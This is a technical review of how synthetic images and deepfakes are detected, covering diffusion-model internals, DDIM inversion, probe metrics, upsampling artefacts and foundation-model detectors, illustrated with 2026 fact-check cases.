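# Detecting deepfakes and other synthetic images from the internal features of image generators

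## What has to be detected, and what happens inside an image generator

An image generator is a neural network, or several joined together, that makes a picture from a written description, another picture, or both. A synthetic image is a picture made wholly or partly by such a model. A deepfake is a synthetic image that falsely depicts a real person or event as if a camera had recorded it. Detection methods usually examine the finished pixels, but a generator computes many millions of intermediate values, called activations, before it produces those pixels. Activations vary with the prompt, the picture and the stage of the process. Some detection methods use them, either while a generator is running or by feeding a suspect picture into a generator afterwards.

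### Four kinds of misleading picture

After riots in France on 17 October 2026, a synthetic image spread online of an elderly Parisian couple in their underwear, whom rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed. Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, reported that OpenAI's verification tool traced the image to OpenAI software, and that the account that first posted it had admitted to the BBC that it was AI-generated. The image also has visible faults. Two heads in the background merge, and two figures speaking to the couple share one pair of legs. Because the whole image was generated, a detector can use evidence from any part of it.

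A face swap keeps a real scene and replaces the person in it. That same week, a post on X paired a picture of a blonde woman in front of a looted shop in Paris with one of apparently the same woman holding a "Refugees welcome here" sign. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) matched the second picture to a stock photograph from London, dated 17 June 2016, in which a different woman wears the same blue sweater among the same signs. Lead Stories calls the picture AI-altered and does not name the technique, but the change is consistent with a face swap. The picture of the shop was a genuine frame from a video of the protests, so a single score for the whole file would not accurately describe either half.

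A local edit changes even less, because a generative model alters part of a real photograph and leaves most pixels as they were. On 22 January 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, whose expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted the same photograph with tears running down Levy Armstrong's face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS that AI was probably used, although the exact method was unclear. Evidence from outside the file exposed the edit. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, described a video of more than seven minutes, shot by Levy Armstrong's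 husband, in which she never appears to cry. Noem's version was also available for comparison, but examiners seldom have an original like that.

The last kind involves no generator, because the image is real and only the story attached to it is false. On 24 October 2026 an X account posted a photograph of the climate activist Greta Thunberg held by police and claimed that she had thrown an exploding box of confetti into a fountain in Rome. Lead Stories' *Greta Thunberg Was NOT Arrested In Rome For Throwing Confetti In Fountain* (2026) reported that a reverse image search dated the photograph to July 2023, and that it showed her arrest in Malmö. The officer's uniform reads "polis", the Swedish word for police, where an Italian uniform would read "polizia". Real video is also misused this way. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found genuine clips of a 2023 shop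 raid in Los Angeles and of street vendors in Madrid circulating as scenes from the French riots.

### Whether AI made an image, and whether it deceives

The picture of the elderly couple carried an AI flag when it first appeared on X, but other users reshared it without one. A detector would give both posts the same score because the pixels stayed the same, but people who saw the reshared version had less reason to believe the picture was AI-generated.

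Images and videos labelled as AI-generated can still be treated as false information. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and the evidence they can counterfeit, describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The post carried an AI label, but the Chinese authorities still detained its publisher because the emergency was false. The review treats whether an image's origin is disclosed, how it was made and whether what it depicts is true as separate questions. The White House relied on the same distinction when a spokesman defended its edited photograph as a meme. A detector could locate the false tears in that photograph exactly, but its output would not show whether viewers were meant to take them as real.

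The problem is worse for the Thunberg photograph, because a perfect detector of synthetic pixels would correctly report that a camera took it, and a careless reader may then take that result as evidence for the caption. Researchers call the use of a real photograph with a misleading caption out-of-context misinformation. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes it as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. Yet *MIC* (2026) observes that most research on AI-generated images concerns whether a model made the image, not whether the image fits the claim attached to it.

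Some systems compare picture and caption. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) adapted a model that reads both together and reached an F1 score of 0.97 on the validation part of a dataset of mismatched pairs. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of misleading pairs found and the share of alarms that were correct.) That is a good result on constructed mismatches, but an arrest photograph fits a caption about an arrest. Apart from one word on a uniform, the evidence against the Rome story was in a 2023 newspaper, and finding it requires searching outside sources. Generator activations don't help with miscaptioned photographs. They are relevant to synthetic scenes, face swaps and local edits, and understanding how requires looking at the steps a generator takes to produce an image.

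### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process to a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model from 2022 that serves as the example below, follows this design.

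Stable Diffusion has three trained parts. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a latent and whose decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Rombach and colleagues trained it to drop fine detail that viewers can't perceive. The second is a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is the text half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and it accepts at most 77 tokens. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) contrasts this limit with later designs. The third is the denoiser, the network that estimates the noise. It is a U-Net, which shrinks its input through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal size. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has about 860 million parameters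 and the text encoder 123 million.

For training, the encoder turns a picture into a clean latent z₀. The training program then picks a timestep t between 1 and 1,000 and mixes in noise:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and aₜ is a fixed number that falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. At timestep 500 in Stable Diffusion's schedule, the latent has a weight of about 0.53 and the noise 0.85. At timestep 1,000 the weights are about 0.07 and 1.00, so almost nothing of the picture is left. The denoiser receives zₜ, the timestep t and the encoded prompt c, and estimates the noise as ε(zₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the denoiser's parameters to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − ε(zₜ, t, c)‖².

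The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention. At each position in the picture, the network computes how strongly that position matches each token in the prompt, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the tokens in those proportions. If the prompt mentions a cat and a bird, the weights for "cat" tend to be high where the cat is taking shape, as the weight maps in *A-STAR* (2023) illustrate.

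To generate an image, the text encoder processes the prompt, and a random number generator supplies a latent of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, and a formula called the sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner one. These two steps repeat at lower and lower timesteps, often 20 to 50 of them instead of all 1,000. Broad layout tends to settle early, while the latent is still mostly noise, and texture tends to settle late. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder therefore produces most of the finest detail in the file, whereas the denoiser determines what the scene contains. A detector may be picking up traces of either the decoder or the denoiser.

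**Classifier-free guidance.** Left to itself, the denoiser follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is to run it twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and to exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε(zₜ, t, empty) + w · [ε(zₜ, t, c) − ε(zₜ, t, empty)]

With w = 1, the guided value equals the estimate with the prompt. Stable Diffusion usually uses w = 7.5. If the estimate is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.20 with it, the guided value is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.85, well above both. One network can make both estimates because its developers blanked out the prompt for some of the training examples. The method is called "classifier-free" because an earlier method needed a separate classifier to steer the process. Guidance produces two sets of activations to read at every step, one from each pass. Only one pass receives the prompt directly, but after the first step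 the prompt also influences the other, because both passes start from the same latent, which the prompt has helped to shape.

**DDIM inversion.** Many samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, can do without it, and then the same starting noise and prompt always lead to the same picture. The sampler first works out which clean latent the current estimate implies, and then mixes that latent with the estimated noise in the proportions of the next timestep, s:

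ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

zₛ = √aₛ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − aₛ) · ε̂

In generation, s is lower than t. If s is higher than t, the same two lines run the process backwards, from a finished picture towards the noise from which it could have come. This is called DDIM inversion, and it works on any picture, including a suspect one. It is only approximate, because an exact reversal would need the noise estimate at zₛ, which is not yet known. The procedure uses the estimate at zₜ instead. Small steps keep the error small, but strong guidance increases it. With a suspect picture, the examiner also usually has to guess the prompt or leave it blank. A successful inversion proves nothing by itself, because real photographs also yield a noise latent. Any evidence has to come from a systematic difference between the results for real and synthetic pictures.

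Not all generators have a U-Net. A diffusion transformer keeps the noising and denoising but denoises with a transformer that works on patches of the latent. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* describes this as the design behind Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. An autoregressive generator represents the picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts each token from those before it, without any denoising.

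### One picture and its activations

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values per position. The resulting latent is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is one forty-eighth as many. Each position in the latent stands roughly for a block of eight by eight pixels. A tear sixteen pixels long spans about two of the 64 positions down the side of the grid, so a local edit may leave little for a method that works on latents to detect.

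Inside the U-Net, the grid shrinks from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 while the number of values per position grows, and then both changes reverse. A program can copy the values at any point in this process.

| Where to read | Size for this picture | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder's output | 77 × 768 | The prompt, one vector per token |
| Latent | 64 × 64 × 4 | The compressed picture, with the noise of the current timestep |
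| U-Net, outermost layers | 64 × 64 × 320 | Small regions |
| U-Net, narrowest layer | 8 × 8 × 1,280 | Large regions and their relation to one another |
| Cross-attention weights, at one of four grid sizes | 16 × 16 × 77 for each attention unit | How strongly each region draws on each token |
| Denoiser's output | 64 × 64 × 4 | The noise estimate |
| Decoder, last layers | 512 × 512 × 128 | Fine detail near the final pixels |

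Each value from the denoiser also comes from a particular timestep and from a pass with or without the prompt. Guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so fifty steps take a hundred passes, and a study that reports results from "the activations" has chosen a few combinations of layer, timestep and pass. For a suspect picture, the examiner can encode the picture, add noise for one chosen timestep, run the denoiser once and keep the values from one layer, instead of running the full process.

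### Probes and scores

The most common way to use such values is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input while the network stays fixed. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Averaging the narrowest layer of the U-Net over its 64 positions leaves 1,280 numbers per image, so the probe learns 1,280 weights and one constant from images labeled real or synthetic. It needs very little computation compared with the generator.

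Probes are judged by the same measures as any other detector. Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 images, 100 of them synthetic, and the detector flags every image that scores above a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real photographs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, the share of synthetic images that the detector flags, is 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of real photographs that it wrongly flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Plain accuracy is 94.5%, which is misleadingly high because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on these images. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on synthetic images (90%) and on real ones (95%). It is 92.5% for this detector and 50%, the same as guessing, for one that never flags anything.

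The chance that a flagged image is synthetic is separate from these figures, and on this desk it is 90 out of 135, or two in three. If only one image in a hundred were synthetic, the same detector would flag 90 synthetic images and 495 real photographs out of 10,000, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

All of this depends on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every synthetic image scores above every real one. A detector with a high AUC can still make useless decisions if its threshold is badly chosen. If every real photograph scored 0.6 and every synthetic image 0.8, AUC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every image and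 balanced accuracy would be 50%.

### Using activations without understanding them

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of images in its test, but not what that information is. Suppose that all the real photographs in a training set had been JPEG-compressed and none of the synthetic images had. A probe could score highly by detecting compression marks alone, and would then fail on synthetic images from social media, where compression is routine. The probe's 1,280 weights would give little indication that it relied on compression, because a single activation seldom has an obvious meaning.

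To understand the generator, a researcher also has to identify an internal feature, meaning a pattern or direction in the activations that carries information about the input or output, and say what it stands for in terms that others can check on new pictures. Cross-attention weights partly help with this, because researchers can compare a map of them with the picture. For other activations, researchers try tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite them as a few active features from a large learned set. A probe may read out information that the generator doesn't use to make the picture. To find out, researchers can change the feature during generation and look at the result.

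How much it matters to know why a probe works depends on the job. A probe that stays accurate on new data may be enough for sorting a million uploads, even if nobody can explain it. An explanation matters much more to someone who must justify a detector's result in court or predict whether it will work on next month's generator.

### Three kinds of access

The internal features available for detection depend on which files and models an investigator has. A newsroom with the picture of the Paris couple has only an image file, often recompressed by several platforms. The source generator, the model that made the image, may be unknown or unavailable. The newsroom can still pass the file through a reference generator, an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and study the activations there or the difference between the file and the reconstructed image. Those activations show how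 the reference generator responds to the picture, not how the picture was made. Only tests can show whether they are also useful for detecting images from other models.

The company that runs a generator is far better placed for detection, since it has the prompt and can read the real activations at every step. Users of a hosted service such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 receive only the finished image. A classifier that reads the activations before the image is finished is called a generation-time monitor, and it could stop a forbidden image partway through. However, the company can't see images made elsewhere or know what caption someone will later give a picture.

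An auditor may also have access to a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. With these, the auditor can check, before the model has made any particular picture, whether it reproduces photographs from its training data, whether a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, and whether it can produce the likeness of a given person. The auditor can also run the model on any prompt and record every activation. Anyone else who downloads the weights can do the same, and can just as easily remove a monitor that the developer built in. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 is available for download, and Wu and colleagues note that copies on private machines run outside the moderation of any hosted account.

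## Set the baseline: detectors that do not use a generator's internals

Most people who check a suspect picture have only the file, and most detectors need only that. Some classify the pixels directly, and others pass them through a vision network that can't generate images. The best are very accurate, at least on benchmarks, so reading a generator's activations is worth the extra work only if it beats them or provides something they lack.

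### Traces of upsampling

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. The image-making network starts from a short list of random numbers and enlarges it, layer by layer, into a full-size image. This enlarging, called upsampling, leaves a trace in the image.

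Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, worked out where the trace comes from. A layer that doubles the size of a grid in effect inserts a zero after every value and then runs a small filter over the result to fill the gaps. The inserted zeros have a simple effect on the picture's frequencies, which describe it as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole image to flicker from one pixel to the next. For a row of N values x(n), the strength of wave k is

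X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

A row of two values, 4 and 2, has the spectrum (6, 2). Inserting zeros makes the row (4, 0, 2, 0) and its spectrum (6, 2, 6, 2), which is the original spectrum repeated. The same happens to a row of any length N, because the zeros add nothing to the sum and the remaining terms repeat after N waves. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so most of a photograph's energy is in the slow waves. The repeated spectrum puts a copy of that energy among the fast waves, where a photograph has little.

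The filter in an upsampling layer is supposed to remove the extra copy of the spectrum that upsampling creates, but a filter learned by the network may not do so. A fixed smoothing filter removes more of the copy but still leaves some behind, and a stronger one blurs the picture. In a fake face from a generator with two upsampling layers, Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height. These appear in the picture as a faint checkerboard.

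In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) measured how much information such patterns carry. They fitted a simple linear classifier to 20,000 faces, half of them photographs and half from a GAN called StyleGAN. It classified 75.8% of 10,000 new images correctly from raw pixels, and all of them when the images were converted to frequencies. They also trained StyleGAN three times on smaller pictures of bedrooms, changing only how it filled the gaps during upsampling. A linear classifier detected the patterns with 98.2% accuracy when StyleGAN copied the nearest pixel, but with 86.0% and 84.2% accuracy when it used two smoother methods. This is fairly direct evidence that upsampling causes the patterns.

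Developers may be able to remove these peaks from the spectra of generated images. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that Durall and colleagues proposed a training penalty for unnatural spectra. Frank and colleagues tried a similar penalty, but it either had no effect or made training collapse. A later GAN, StyleGAN3, has an architecture designed to weaken the peaks.

Ordinary file handling also damages the trace. Frank and colleagues trained a small network on image frequencies to tell which of four GANs, if any, had made a bedroom picture, and it was 99.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when they applied JPEG compression to about half of the test images, then recovered to 94.8% when they also compressed some of the training images.

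For a while, detectors seemed to work well on images from generators they had not been trained on. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) reported that a classifier trained on one model's images could also recognise images from other models, but warned that this might not last. It also pointed out that a forger needs only one image to get past the detector, and can keep generating until one does.

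Diffusion models leave similar traces, though these are much weaker in some models than in others. Stable Diffusion's decoder doubles the latent's width and height three times. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues ran a noise filter on 1,000 images from each generator, averaged what the filter removed, and examined the spectrum of the result. Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, another early diffusion model, had strong peaks like those of GANs. The peaks were much weaker for DALL-E 2 and ADM. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) cites evidence that diffusion models also fail to reproduce the highest frequencies of photographs.

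Corvi and colleagues then tested four detectors, trained only on images from a GAN called ProGAN, on images from twelve generators. After resizing and compression, the best detector had an AUC of 93.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for Stable Diffusion, but its accuracy was only 58.1%. It ranked the images well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. In a second test, they averaged this detector's output with that of a copy trained on images from a diffusion model. Recalibrating the scores with two real and two synthetic images per generator raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 87.8%. This requires knowing which generator to calibrate for, which a newsroom rarely knows about a file from social media.

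### What happens when the peaks are gone

Because the peaks are so visible in averaged spectra, many researchers assumed that trained detectors relied on them. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, tested this assumption by deleting the peaks. They converted each synthetic image to frequencies, set the values at and around the peaks to zero, and converted it back. The peaks lie on a regular grid, which corresponds to patterns repeating every 8 or 16 pixels, so one mask works for many images. A detector that depends on the peaks should then miss images it caught before.

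They ran seven published neural detectors on uncompressed images from eight generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Flux. Five of the seven flagged more than 70% of the images before masking. Of these five, only the 2022 detector by Corvi and colleagues lost much of its recall on average. It lost 45% of its original recall when the mask removed patterns that repeat every 8 pixels, and 51% with the 16-pixel mask. Three others lost less than 10% under either mask. The fifth lost 11% with the 8-pixel mask and 26% with the 16-pixel mask, mostly on images from Flux.1 and SDXL.

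For comparison, Mandelli and colleagues built a detector that only measures the energy at the peaks. With its threshold set to flag 5% of real photographs, it caught about three quarters of the synthetic images, including nearly all of those from Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Flux 1.1 Pro. Removing the peaks made it almost useless for most generators. The peaks are strong evidence in an unaltered file, but most of the trained detectors work without them.

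Mandelli and colleagues offer a possible reason. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which produces a grid of peaks in real photographs too. Developers usually compress some training images so that a detector will work on files from the internet, and the detector may learn from these images to ignore such grids. The experiment doesn't show what the detectors use instead.

### A frozen encoder and a linear classifier

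In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) took a network trained to distinguish ProGAN images from photographs and tested it on photographs and images from a latent diffusion model. It correctly classified 99.6% of the photographs but only 3% of the synthetic images, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. The network had learned to recognise ProGAN's traces and treated everything else as real.

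Their remedy was to take features from a network that had never learned the task. It works like this:

1. Crop or resize the suspect image to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Pass it through the image half of CLIP, whose text half Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. The version they used cuts the image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and combines information from them over 24 layers. Its weights stay frozen, meaning that nothing in it changes during the detector's training.
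3. Keep the vector of 768 numbers that comes out at the end.
4. Feed the vector to a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number and returns a score.

Only the last step involves learning about synthetic images. It trains the same kind of probe one could train on a generator's activations, except that the features come from CLIP, which can't generate images. Such detectors are called foundation-model detectors, after the large general-purpose models that supply the features. Ojha and colleagues also tried a version with no training, which stores the vectors of known real and synthetic images and gives a suspect image the label of its nearest neighbour.

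With ProGAN as the only source of synthetic training images, the linear version averaged about 82% accuracy on images from diffusion models and the autoregressive model DALL-E, compared with 53% to 58% for the conventionally trained networks. The advantage disappeared when Ojha and colleagues let CLIP's own weights change during training, so CLIP's architecture can't be the reason for it. Frozen networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs, also did far worse. The method seems to need frozen features from a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images.

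*Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2023) made the real and generated training images more alike by pairing each captioned photograph with a picture generated from its caption. This kept the classifier from relying on differences in subject, such as one group containing more dogs. Trained on 10,000 such pairs, some of them resized and compressed, the detector averaged an AUC of 89.4 over three families of generators.

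They also tested whether the CLIP detector used the traces described above. Shrinking Stable Diffusion images to a quarter of their size removes the peaks. This reduced the AUC of Corvi and colleagues' detector from 100 to below 50, while the CLIP detector's AUC stayed above 90. In the reverse test, they passed real photographs through the autoencoder of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, which adds peaks without visibly changing the pictures. The CLIP detector was again less affected, although its AUC fell from 90.1 to 84.0 on one set of images.

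Its threshold was less dependable, with an average accuracy of 73.1% at a fixed value of 0.5. Mandelli and colleagues later included this detector among the seven they tested. At its default setting, it flagged only 21% of the synthetic images, before they removed any peaks. A frozen encoder alone doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch images from new generators.

### Larger encoders

Later encoders gave much better results. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (August 2026), Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva trained linear classifiers on the features of several models, using 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs. These came from a version of GenImage, a common benchmark, that other researchers had corrected for biases such as differences in compression. They tested the classifiers on images from ten generators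 and took the real photographs from a different collection, so that the classifiers couldn't rely on quirks of the training photographs.

The strongest encoder was DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without captions. Its largest version, ViT-7B, has about seven billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser. The figures below are AUCs on a scale of 0 to 100.

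| Encoder | Average of ten generators | Stable Diffusion 3 | Firefly | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 84.9 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 94.1 | 81.1 | 76.9 | 98.9 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 98.8 | 96.2 | 92.2 | 100 |
| DINOv3 with LoRA | 99.5 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 100 |

The model in the last row uses LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the encoder, so the encoder is not completely frozen. This model performed best, even though Ojha and colleagues had found that retraining CLIP removed its advantage. Perhaps a small adjustment preserves most of the general features while full retraining overwrites them, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

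The averages include Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the detectors had seen in training. They hardly change without it, at 84.3 for OpenCLIP, 98.6 for ViT-7B and 99.4 with LoRA. The results on PixelDiT are the most interesting, because that model works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder. A detector that had only learned to recognise Stable Diffusion's decoder should have failed on its images. PixelDiT also came out in November 2025, after DINOv3, so DINOv3 can't have been trained on its images.

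The smaller DINOv3 model, ViT-L, scores well on average but reached only 76.9 on Adobe's Firefly. Anyone choosing a smaller encoder to save computing time would need to check its scores on individual generators as well as the mean. The ten generators include no commercial system as recent as GPT Image 2.5, and all the test images were wholly synthetic. Local edits may be much harder for this design to detect. When a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels is reduced to 224 by 224, a tear 16 pixels long shrinks to 7 pixels, half the length of one of CLIP's patches.

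Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva applied blur, resizing, JPEG compression and random noise to the test images. Compression and resizing, which badly hurt the older detectors, had little effect on the ViT-7B detector. Its balanced accuracy remained fairly stable even at a JPEG quality of 55. Only strong blur or noise made it miss many synthetic images, and even then it raised few false alarms.

Passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder raised the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 4.5%. If one image in a hundred were synthetic, even a 2.1% rate would mean about two false alarms for every correct detection.

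### Why these detectors work

The 2026 experiments by Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva suggest that detectors built on CLIP and DINOv3 rely on something other than faults in the scene, such as impossible shadows or odd hands. Scene faults had seemed a likely explanation because both models are good at recognising what a picture shows. In 2023, Cozzolino and colleagues had suggested that their CLIP detector relied on higher-level semantic features.

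They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 to make pairs of images that showed the same thing but differed in origin. They ran DDIM inversion on 1,000 real photographs, taking each one part of the way towards noise, and then ran the generator forwards again. The depth of the inversion controls how much of the picture the generator rebuilds. At a small depth, the result looks almost identical to the photograph, while inversion all the way to noise often produces a visibly different scene. They used each photograph's own caption as the prompt and kept the guidance weight at 1 to limit the inversion error.

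Two standard measures of similarity between the photograph and its copy barely changed up to about half of the full depth, but the detector's average score passed 0.5 at a much smaller depth. The copies it classified as synthetic still showed the same people and objects in the same places, so detection can't have required a fault in the scene.

The autoencoder doesn't fully explain the detections either. False positives rose only slightly when photographs went through the encoder and decoder without denoising, so the detector usually still classifies these photographs as real. Most of what it responds to must therefore come from the denoising steps. This distinguishes it from detectors that look for upsampling peaks, which the decoder alone can produce.

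To find which frequencies contain the evidence, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva took copies of photographs made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 40% of the full depth. They combined the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and the reverse. Because the two images are so alike, combining them should add few artefacts. If the detector depended on fine texture, its verdict would depend on which image supplied the high frequencies.

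Low frequencies determined the verdict. Hybrids with the copy's low frequencies tended to score as synthetic, even when all the finest detail came from the photograph. Putting only the photograph's very lowest frequencies into a copy was enough to change the verdict from synthetic to real. This held for DINOv3, with and without LoRA, and for MetaCLIP 2. The reliance on low frequencies also explains why the detectors withstand compression and resizing, which mostly remove fine detail.

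**Measuring variety.** The last experiment looked for a statistical difference in the latents. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva cut the latents of many images into small blocks and calculated how many independent directions the blocks vary in. If pⱼ is the share of the total variance along direction j, the effective dimensionality is

ED = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

ED is 4 when four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, but only about 1.2 when one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each. The total variance of the copies fell as the inversion went deeper. Their ED also fell until around three quarters of the full depth, then partly recovered. The generator seems to replace some of the variety of real photographs with a narrower range of patterns.

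This fits the other results but is weaker evidence about the detector. Nobody has shown that DINOv3's features register the loss of variance, or that restoring the variance would make a copy pass as real. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva acknowledge that they have no full mathematical description of the cue and don't know how denoising produces it. The inversion experiment shows that the detector can work without faults in the scene, but a picture made from a prompt may contain such faults, and the detector could be using them too.

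The researchers used Stable Diffusion only for controlled experiments, where they could change an image's origin without changing its content. The detector doesn't run Stable Diffusion when it examines a suspect picture, and the experiments don't use the denoiser's internal activations. The analysis covers two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion. The high score on PixelDiT suggests that generators without an autoencoder leave similar evidence, but researchers would need to repeat the experiments on such a model to find out whether the cue is the same.

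### Comparing an image with a blurred copy

All the detectors above that use CLIP or DINOv3 take their features from the end of the encoder or close to it, which may not be the best place. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a caption seldom depends on the traces that a generator leaves, so this training does little to preserve them in the last layers. Or and Azencot (2025), in *Unraveling Hidden Representations*, trained a separate classifier on each layer of CLIP and found that the middle layers separated real from synthetic images better than the first or last. Given only 15 examples from the generator under test, classifiers on the middle layers averaged over 90% accuracy. In another test, they sorted images into two clusters and used a classifier trained on 200 ProGAN images to label each cluster as a whole. The middle layer gave 91.9% accuracy on average, against 68.7%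 for the last.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, use the middle layers without training a classifier at all. They make a copy of the suspect image with defocus blur, the kind that an out-of-focus lens produces, and pass both versions through CLIP. At layer 13 of 24 they compare the two feature vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

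S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

S is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and gets smaller as the angle between them grows. The method flags an image as synthetic when S is below a threshold, on the assumption that blurring changes the features of a synthetic image more than those of a photograph.

The method changes no weights, but Huang and colleagues did use labelled images from GenImage to find out which layer works best. They also compared eight ways of disturbing the image. Replacing blur with Gaussian noise lowered the AUC on GenImage from 0.930 to 0.674 (on a scale of 0 to 1). Replacing CLIP with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, lowered it from 0.930 to 0.820.

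The score of 0.930 is an average over eight generators, with scores ranging from 0.999 on GLIDE to 0.800 on Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model. AIDE, the best trained detector in the comparison, averaged 0.899. Huang and colleagues' method also beat three methods that need no training, including AEROBLADE, which uses a generator's autoencoder to measure reconstruction error. However, they describe no correction for the differences in file format and compression that led Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva to use an adjusted version of GenImage. Compression could plausibly change how an image responds to blur, so these file differences may account for some of the 0.930.

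The result on Forensics Small is more persuasive. That benchmark contains about 278,000 synthetic images from 4,803 generators, and Huang and colleagues kept the layer they had chosen on GenImage. The AUC was 0.891, against 0.847 for the best trained detector, NPR. This result can't be compared directly with those of the DINOv3 detectors, because the two groups used different test images.

The blurring method and the linear classifier could both replace CLIP with any network that turns pictures into informative features. That includes the denoiser of an image generator, which is the idea behind a detector called FRIDA. A generator's features therefore have to be judged against DINOv3's, and coming from a generator is no advantage in itself.

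### Models that know about the world

A foundation-model detector returns one number without giving reasons. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and answer in words, can also serve as detectors. A user can give one a suspect image and ask whether it is genuine and what evidence supports the answer.

Part of that evidence is in the picture. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva mention asymmetries, inconsistent perspective and implausible shapes among the faults such models can analyse. In the picture of the elderly couple in Paris, a model might identify the merged heads and shared legs, which an editor could check by eye. These faults are becoming rarer. Corvi and colleagues predicted in 2022 that generators would soon stop making visible errors, and the 2023 CLIP study by Cozzolino and colleagues already described them as less frequent.

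The other part comes from outside the picture, and a language model can use information that no pixel classifier has. That information may include what Swedish police uniforms look like, which buildings stand on a particular square, or whether two politicians could have met on the date in the caption. The model can also look for earlier copies of an image if it has a search tool. A model that read the officer's uniform and found the 2023 news coverage could reject the claim that Greta Thunberg was arrested in Rome. It could also find Kristi Noem's version of the White House's edited photograph and compare the faces in the two.

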